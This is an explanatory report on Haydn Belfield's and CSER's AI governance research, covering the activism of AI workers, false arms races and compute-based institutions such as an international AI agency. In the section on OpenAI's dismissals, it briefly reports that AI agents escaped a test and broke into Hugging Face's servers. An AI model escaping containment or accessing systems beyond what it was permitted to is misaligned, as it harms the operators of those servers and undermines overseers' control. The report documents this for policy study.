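# AI Governance and Policy Research by Haydn Belfield and Colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

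## The centre, the researchers and the basic ideas

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research group at Cambridge University. Its staff study existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, and advise governments and companies on making such events less likely. The risks they study include pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Haydn Belfield joined the centre in January 2017 and has worked mostly on AI and security. He has written about protests by AI companies' staff, arms races, and ways for governments to oversee AI through the supply of computer chips. He has also sent a good deal of advice to the UK government and others.

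### How the centre began

According to CSER (2021), the centre began with a conversation in a Copenhagen cab in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, talked about how badly the world needed research on global catastrophes. They brought in Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had already written a book on the subject, *Our Final Century*. The centre was formally founded in 2012. While it was still new, Rees said in remarks carried by the South China Morning Post that it was needed because the main threats to human survival now come from people and no longer from nature.

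According to Tallinn, one founder wanted strong links to the UK government, another wanted the topic to have more impact in the world, and a third wanted in-depth academic thinking. Belfield's work mostly serves the first of these aims. Tallinn also recalled that the field was short of money, talent and reputation. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the centre's earliest postdoctoral researchers, had worried that outsiders would dismiss the field as doom-mongering, but by 2021 she thought it had become much more serious. Both were insiders speaking at an anniversary event, so their accounts may be favourable to the centre, but its staff did triple to about 28 people in Belfield's first five years.

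CSER shares its AI work with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, which studies the opportunities and challenges of AI over the coming decades. The Leverhulme Trust funds that centre with a £10 million grant, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and it has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The two centres run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its researchers try to identify AI developments that could have extreme or long-lasting effects, look for measures that would help across many possible futures, and then work with governments and companies to put those measures into practice.

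Because of this overlap, "CSER research" is an imprecise label. Belfield was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre while he worked at CSER, and the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* page lists him as a full research fellow of that centre. His longest solo paper on governing AI, from September 2024, gives only the Leverhulme Centre as his affiliation.

### Belfield and his co-authors

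In an interview on the CSER website, Belfield dates his interest in existential risk to Christmas 2003, when his parents gave him Rees's book. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. He then worked in Parliament for several Labour MPs, one of them in the Shadow Cabinet. He also worked on two referendums, a general election and two leadership contests, all of which, by his own account, went "pretty disastrously for Labour". In 2016 he worked part-time for the Global Priorities Project, a policy group at Oxford, and co-wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Finnish government. CSER then advertised for a project manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research, which broadly matched his background.

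He has also pursued a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page gives the thesis title as "Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots". The thesis is about why arms control has succeeded with some weapons and failed with others, and what people governing AI can learn from the record on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons. He has reasoned from older weapons to AI in much of his writing since.

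Belfield's Google Scholar profile lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It is unclear when he moved there. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from before that year's Paris summit, lists him at Cambridge and two of his co-authors at DeepMind, so he probably moved later. The timing matters because his proposals would regulate companies including DeepMind. He was at Cambridge when his activism study and his two main papers on chips came out.

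Shahar Avin worked at CSER and co-wrote all three of the large joint reports from 2018 to 2021, but several of Belfield's other closest collaborators never worked there. Jess Whittlestone worked on the shared programme from the Leverhulme side. Christian Ruhl, who wrote with Belfield about arms races in 2022, was at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group, and Girish Sastry was at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sastry, Heim and Belfield are listed first, second and third on the 2024 report about computing power.

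### Accidents, misuse and structure

Belfield sorts the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks, a scheme he takes from the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended. His everyday example is the algorithm that helped set British school-leavers' A-level grades in the summer of 2020, after the pandemic had closed exam halls. It was a fairly simple statistical formula rather than modern AI, but it illustrates how a flawed system can change someone's life chances once an institution relies on it. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, as terrorists might with a swarm of armed drones.

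Structural risk is harder to picture because nothing has to malfunction and nobody has to intend harm. Belfield borrows an example from Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, in which North and South Korea each install automated defences along their border. The two systems react to each other faster than any officer can follow, and the exchange grows into a "flash war". The scenario is modelled on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to send American share prices plunging and then back up within minutes.

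Sorting risks this way is useful because they need different remedies. Better testing prevents accidents but does little to stop a terrorist whose drones work as intended, and preventing a flash war requires some understanding between the two sides. In practice the categories overlap. A company that fears a rival may release a system before it has finished testing, and any resulting accident has a structural cause.

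Belfield partly addresses this by also asking how many developers are competing. He distinguishes *racing*, in which too many rivals hurry, take shortcuts on safety and make conflict more likely, from *dominance*, in which one company or state wins and makes decisions for everybody with little to check it. In early 2022 he thought researchers had said plenty about racing and too little about dominance. He suggests countering racing with joint safety research between companies and arms control between states. For dominance, he suggests competition law and regulation to restrain companies, and pressure from other countries and civil society to restrain states. He credits such pressure with helping to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War.

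These remedies can conflict, because companies that cooperate on safety may break the competition laws meant to keep any one of them from dominating. Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua examined this problem in a 2021 article on AI and antitrust in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*.

### Compute, training runs and frontier AI

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Its developers feed it text, images or other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until its output improves. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic this takes, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. It can last months, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. (Chip makers also use "FLOPS" to mean operations *per second*, a measure of speed.) "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run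 AI, and also the chips and data centres that supply it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training run for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the run for GPT-4, in 2022, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Over those three years, the estimated cost of the run rose from $50,000 to $41 million.

Belfield measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and treats GPT-4's computer as equivalent to about 10,000 of them. One H100 can do at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. Ten thousand would then do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and would need roughly 5 million seconds, or about two months, to reach the larger figure.

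Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Belfield defines frontier models as those that use the most training compute yet and may pose significant risks to national security. The frontier therefore moves over time. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and a training run of its size is now trivial.

A model might also meet only one part of the definition, since a smaller model could turn out to be dangerous and an enormous one harmless. Belfield accepts that regulating dangerous abilities themselves would be more direct. But he argues that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, whereas anyone planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will take.

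Belfield says that all this depends on "scaling laws" continuing to hold, so that more compute and data reliably give better models. On that basis, he thought in September 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Hardly any company could afford such a run, so a regulator would have only a handful of firms to watch. He says the case would be weaker if scaling failed, if better algorithms got the same results from far less compute, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many scattered sites, which would make it harder to spot.

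### The earlier joint reports

Before working on compute, Belfield joined three large collaborations. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments could exploit AI in cyberattacks, physical attacks and political manipulation. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on and what to publish. It also recommended that the field adopt practices from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points.

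*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) addressed a different problem, which is that outsiders have no way to check the promises AI companies make about safety. It proposed ten remedies, including independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and a shared record of AI incidents. Another was to measure more precisely how much compute a project uses, an early sign of Belfield's later interest in the subject.

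"Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI", published in *Science* in 2021, summarised that report for a wider scientific audience. By then dozens of organisations had adopted ethical principles for AI, but the article argued that such principles leave open how to put them into practice. Like the report, it recommended red teams, outside audits and incident sharing, so that developers could earn trust through behaviour that others can verify.

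The author lists on Belfield's CSER profile give some idea of how much of this work is his. He is eighteenth of 26 names on the 2018 report, which also include Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic. He is fourth of 59 in 2020 and second of 12 in *Science*. The University of Oxford page lists him as one of the lead authors of the 2020 report, so he clearly contributed substantially, but nobody outside the group could say which of its ten remedies came from him. Listed authors may also disagree with parts of a paper, and Velasco and colleagues, thirty of them, warn that authorship of their memo does not imply support for every recommendation. The papers Belfield wrote alone are a safer guide to his own views, above all the 2020 activism study and the 2024 paper on institutions.

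### What the evidence can answer

The research that followed uses three different kinds of evidence. The activism study and the work on arms races rely on case studies, which can show that something happened and how, such as a company's staff making it give up a contract or a government racing against a rival that was not racing. Case studies are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because there are few cases and researchers tend to pick the memorable ones.

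The papers on compute combine facts about the supply chain (who makes the chips, how many a training run needs) with designs for new institutions. They examine whether a rule could work if governments wanted it to. Whether governments will want it to is a political question that supply-chain facts cannot settle.

The researchers also submit written evidence to parliamentary inquiries and government reviews. These submissions record what they asked for and when, so anyone can compare them with what governments later did. Showing that a submission influenced policy is much harder than showing that the two match, because other people were often asking for the same thing and officials seldom say whose submission changed their minds.

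## Case studies of AI workers' activism and of arms races

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract that thousands of its staff had objected to. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) asks how employees achieved this and whether they can expect to keep succeeding. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they are scarce. Belfield broadly agrees, but he asks how long the shortage will last.

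### Three groups of cases

Belfield counts anything from a private conversation with a diplomat to a strike as activism. He sorts his cases, which date from 2013 to 2019, into autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and employee organising.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and governments agreed that year to discuss these weapons at the UN. In 2015, some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not develop them. The boycott had a clearer result than the letter, presumably because only one university had to rule out one project, whereas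 a ban on autonomous weapons needs the consent of many governments.

After a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, more than 8,000 people signed a letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. Researchers also founded institutes, wrote principles and advised governments. Some sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group, and a commissioner indicated that the group's work would shape EU law. It is hard to say what would have counted as failure for this activism on ethics and safety, since nearly everybody favours "beneficial" AI and few companies had to give anything up.

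Google's staff got the company to give up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. News of Google's involvement broke in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Others were fighting a plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and two of them complained that opposing one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

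### Researchers as experts and as employees

Belfield explains these episodes in two ways. Governments need to consult AI researchers, and companies need to keep them.

For the researchers' influence as experts he uses the idea of an epistemic community. This is a network of recognised specialists who agree on how their field works, what counts as good evidence and what policy they want. The nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are his main precedent. The political scientist Mai'a Cross lists five conditions under which such a network tends to persuade people:

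- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has "policy field coherence", meaning that it deals with technical systems, has respected data, and has goals compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts get in early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

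Belfield thought AI researchers mostly met these conditions in 2020. But there could be no data on the harm done by weapons that hadn't been deployed, and he expected the debate to become more fixed and partisan over time.

His other framework comes from the study of labour. Workers who dislike what their employer is doing can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). How much they can change depends on their bargaining power, which is their ability to hurt the employer by refusing its terms and to withstand the consequences themselves. Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis trace bargaining power to five factors. Belfield scores these for AI workers in general, so applying them to Project Maven is partly inference.

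Google runs services that need constant upkeep, so it cannot stockpile them before a dispute with its workers, as a manufacturer might. It also depends on the public's goodwill. Belfield contrasts Google with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients.

The structure of bargaining favoured Google. Few technology workers belong to unions, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. Organisers had to rely on their employers' mailing lists and chat rooms.

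**The technology of production.** A company doing advanced research cannot carry on with a skeleton crew, and replacements are hard to find.

**General economic conditions.** AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so demand clearly exceeded supply. The size of the shortage was uncertain, because estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people.

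**Commitment to collective action.** Besides the 3,000 signatures, some staff resigned. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought were harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Four of the five factors therefore favoured the staff. An appendix adds a third idea, the veto player, which is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. According to the political scientist George Tsebelis, change is harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each is internally united. Belfield suggests that managers and officials planned military AI as if only they had to agree, then discovered that the staff had a say too. This seems right about Google, but Google's staff could withhold only Google's labour, and the Pentagon was free to find other contractors.

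It is also difficult to tell which factors mattered. Belfield calls his cases illustrative, and he chose them knowing how most had turned out. He mentions but does not analyse letters by staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce opposing work for American immigration and border agencies. None of the letters had clearly succeeded, although these employees, like Google's, were skilled and well paid. If the same conditions produced a win at Google but not elsewhere, something else must explain the difference, and the paper has no comparison group to help identify it. Belfield also conducted anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats, but he mentions them only in the acknowledgements and does not report how many people he spoke to or what they told him.

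### Google's staff try again

Belfield ended by asking whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would stay united. Events since 2025 provide some evidence on these questions.

In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise, dating from the Maven dispute, not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026, while the company was negotiating over putting its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks, more than 600 employees asked its chief executive to refuse. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the employees objected that they could never know how the military was using their technology in classified work.

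Google signed anyway, for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed current and former staff about why they had lost. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven in 2018, blamed layoffs and said Google had since closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Belfield had expected the structure of bargaining to stay much the same or improve slightly for workers. He did not consider that a company might respond to a defeat by removing the tools that had helped its workers win.

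This time, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had also accepted similar terms, so refusing would have hurt Google more and withheld less from the Pentagon. Anthropic refused, insisting on limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and contractors to stop using its products within six months. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had backed Anthropic's limits in a joint letter in February.

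Protest still had some effect at OpenAI. After a staff revolt, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. This fits Belfield's point that companies selling to the public are easier to embarrass.

Maven continued without Google. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", that Palantir's Maven system had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...". If the reports are right, the company with the strictest limits was supplying a later version of the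 programme that Google's staff had rejected. The 2018 protest probably changed who did the work but did little to stop it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-written the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development with Belfield and many others. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

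OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

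The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected, orally but never in writing, to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to examine the incident, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she clicked on the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. It has not done so. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" named METR among four outside groups that would work inside the company.

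Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings. Either way, OpenAI was willing to lose three specialists in a small field when the loss was bound to attract attention. That is weak evidence that scarce skills protect individuals less than Hassabis's remark implied. The effect on others may matter more, since the three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Confidentiality agreements were already a grievance in 2024, when thirteen people signed a letter complaining that the agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. The letter was covered in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

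### Talent and unity in 2026

Belfield treated the supply of talent as a number of people, looking at doctoral places, university enrolments and online courses, and acknowledged that demand might grow just as fast. He did not foresee that AI would soon write most of the leading labs' code. A walkout is less of a threat to a company that can keep its products running with fewer engineers, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that automation had already made internal pushback harder to mount. That is one participant's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If AI does the routine work, however, the researchers who direct it could become harder to replace, so bargaining power may be shifting from the wider workforce that signs petitions to the few people who lead teams.

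Employees of rival companies have united on a scale Belfield did not see in 2020. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 by one count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. An early copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. But many of their bosses agreed. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a supportive statement from the company. The letter is therefore good evidence of an epistemic community but almost no evidence of bargaining power, which can be seen only when management disagrees.

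The signatories said they needed a government because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab keeps going because it fears the others, even if all would prefer a slower pace.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

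In *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belfield (2022) had warned that this kind of fear can be mistaken. The post told the stories of Leo Szilárd, the physicist who pressed for an American atomic bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Ruhl criticised the post in the comments, and the two then wrote an article together, as Ruhl (2022) recounts on the same forum. Their article, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a military build-up that is poorly matched to a state's security environment. In their account, experts come to believe that a dangerous rival is ahead and press for a crash programme, which brings a weapon into the world sooner than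 anyone else would have.

Szilárd and his colleagues feared a Nazi bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers thought it would take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project went ahead, costing 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. Belfield thinks it brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

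Ellsberg feared a "missile gap". American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A secret estimate in June 1961 put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles. The Army and Navy had doubted that the gap existed, but secrecy kept their doubts from spreading.

Ruhl objected that the original post relied on hindsight. In 1942 nobody in America could be sure what Germany was doing, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield accepts this, and the joint article grants that the scientists were right to press ahead that year. But this concession weakens the argument considerably, because a decision can be sensible and still rest on a false belief. Belfield's advice to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before starting to sprint would also have been dangerous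 if the Germans had been sprinting.

The stronger part of his case is about what people did after they learned the facts. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign over it, and the authorities threatened him with deportation if he explained why. The missile build-up likewise continued after the facts were known in 1961. This part of the argument doesn't depend on hindsight, and it applies directly to AI workers. In a reply to a reader, Belfield linked it to his activism paper, saying that experts who can threaten to leave should not give up that power too easily.

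Another reader pointed out that the post drew its lessons from two mistaken races but said little about opposite errors, such as the American belief that the Soviets needed a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the post as a cautionary tale and had not tried to show which mistake is more common.

Sometimes, though, a rival really is arming, and restraint does not stop it. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) argue this about nuclear weapons in *A Misleading Metaphor*. They cite two classified Cold War histories, which found that neither superpower simply matched the other's moves. When American missile numbers levelled off, partly to encourage Soviet restraint, the Soviets built past them. The American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80% since the Berlin Wall fell, and China is now expanding its own quickly. On this view, the United States should arm enough to deter both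 rivals, even if others call the result an arms race. One of Belfield's own examples supports their argument. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest bioweapons programme in history. Belfield rightly presents this as a mistaken race, but it also shows that restraint achieves little if the other side cannot verify it.

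In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed talk of an "AI gap" in China's favour, because America and its allies dominated the chip supply chain and influential research, and more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did. The strongest public models in late 2026 are still American, and the best openly released Chinese ones are some months behind, so anyone claiming that China leads would be repeating the missile-gap mistake. But a few months is a much smaller lead than forty missiles to four, and Chinese developers are plainly building the same kind of technology. The worry has also shifted from who leads now to who will lead later. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Amodei, a signatory of the July statement, has warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. America's current lead does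 not refute that warning, because it is about future models.

Even a real race may not be worth winning. The research group AI Impacts compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. If a developer might lose control of what it builds, a rival building it too is a poor reason to hurry. Each side would most need to know whether the other would slow down in return. Belfield's post suggests some ways to find out, such as watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, following government spending, and monitoring where compute is and how it is being used.

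## Governing AI through computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for "compute governance", which means using control or knowledge of chips and data centres to oversee AI development. They base their case on the fact that a chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas anyone can copy a data file or use a published algorithm. Belfield was one of the report's three corresponding authors.

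### Why chips are easier to govern

They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms make the chips that supply it. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields, and it draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good way to count talent. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build.

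Satellites can spot a data centre but cannot show what it computes, and most large data centres do ordinary work. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to go beyond outside surveillance and propose three uses for compute, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

To improve visibility, cloud companies would report their biggest customers, and a registry would record each top AI chip as it changed hands. Better information might also prevent a repeat of the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had more missiles. Allocation means steering compute towards useful projects, for instance by subsidising medical research or defences against cyberattacks. Enforcement could be as simple as a cloud company refusing a customer who has not passed a safety audit. A more ambitious option would be to build chips that start a large training run only after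 several parties have approved it cryptographically. Some of the reporting had already begun in 2024, while the more exotic hardware still needed basic research. The authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

Belfield and his colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators could therefore leave phones and laptops alone. The share has probably risen with the AI boom since then, but the argument depends only on a clear distinction between AI chips and other chips. That distinction would be harder to draw if developers learned to train large models on thousands of linked gaming PCs.

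Sastry and colleagues argue that only large companies would be affected, because renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million. But their footnote bases this figure on a run the size of GPT-4's, which was a fifth as large. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $500 million, which strengthens their argument.

They acknowledge the dangers. Reports to a regulator could expose private information or trade secrets, and its files would attract foreign spies. Hackers might hijack a remote off-switch. Control over chips could also help a government suppress dissent, or help a powerful company that had captured its regulator. To reduce these risks, they suggest exempting consumer hardware, using cryptography that reveals only whether a company is complying, and reserving controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They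 also want yearly reviews and oversight by courts. These precautions are sensible, but a government inclined to abuse the system could ignore them.

Belfield had already studied the compute supply chain as a problem of market power in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), an article written with Hua for the legal site Verfassungsblog. It points out that competition authorities had investigated the technology giants' data and advertising but paid little attention to their compute. The article covers mergers, abuse of a dominant position, state aid and collusion. For example, a badly designed agreement between chipmakers to add security features could illegally shut out new firms. Belfield and Hua argue that compute is easier to measure than talent or data, and that a regulator can more easily order a company to sell or share it. The article is in some tension with the later work on compute governance,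 because breaking up the supply chain would create more firms to monitor.

### Four institutions held together by chips

In a solo paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield asks what governments could build on this foundation. He begins with domestic rules that place extra legal duties on training runs above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. A company planning such a run would have to notify its government. In time it might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. It would have to guard the model against theft, admit auditors to its data centres and let independent testers examine the model before release.

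Belfield writes that governments have all set their thresholds at around 10²⁶ FLOP, but the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the higher one. Neither rule existed when OpenAI trained it, but a new model of that size would be subject to the EU's extra duties and not to a 10²⁶ rule. On a computer like the one used for GPT-4, a training run would cross the EU threshold after about 29 days and the higher one after more than nine months.

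An International AI Agency would align the national rules. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful nuclear power. The AI agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of frontier AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. Inspections would come late, as they did at the IAEA, which took thirteen years to agree on a standard text for them. He thinks the most likely members are America's allies, without China.

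The Secure Chips Agreement would help the agency enforce compliance. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. (He dates the treaty to 1967, but it opened for signature in 1968.) The agreement would need few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial steps in chipmaking. A country also couldn't easily stockpile chips beforehand, because chips fall behind the state of the art within a few years.

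Verifying where chips are could help enforce the agreement. A server at a known location sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay replies even from a nearby chip.

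Belfield says that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take "a few microseconds longer" to respond. Light travels 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond. China is roughly 8,000 km from Europe, so a signal from a European server would take about 80 milliseconds longer to get there and back, over ten thousand times his figure. The mistake doesn't weaken his proposal, because 80 milliseconds is easy to notice, while ordinary network delays would hide a difference of a few microseconds.

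The last institution he proposes is a US-led public-private partnership, in which the US, its allies and the big AI companies would train frontier models together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which several allies helped to pay for, and admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The US would consult its allies but would probably make the decisions itself.

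All four institutions depend on controlling access to chips. Companies would need to follow domestic rules to get enough chips for a frontier training run, and countries would need the agency's approval to import them. Chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would give private developers a strong reason to join. If the United States decides to sell chips for some other reason, such as trade, the institutions would lose much of their leverage.

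Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
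| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are his own judgement, not measurements, and he says the field has no consensus on the matter. He argues that companies cut corners under commercial pressure, while a single government might use powerful AI against its rivals or its own citizens. Allies would make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret.

The allied project ranks first in five of the seven rows, but this overstates its lead. The rows for "non-adversarial", "peaceful" and "not prone to misuse" are identical, and much of their reasoning rests on the same worry about one government holding too much power. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. If coming last on feasibility means the allied project will never happen, its other scores hardly matter. China might dispute the top mark for peacefulness, since the project is meant to keep a clear lead over it.

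### The nuclear analogy and other objections

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that testing frontier models will supply the evidence they need to agree. That may be too hopeful, because governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about what the next generation of models will do. Some critics also call the IAEA a failure, but Belfield thinks it has done well at setting safeguards and catching violations.

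Another objection to compute governance is that AI is software. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, wrote that nuclear weapons are tangible while "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". Belfield answers that the trained model may be intangible but the training run is not, since it needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He is right about training, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, other people can use them without repeating the run. Compute governance therefore has to work before the weights get out. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear technology has no obvious parallel to published weights, because a bomb design is of little use without the material to build it.

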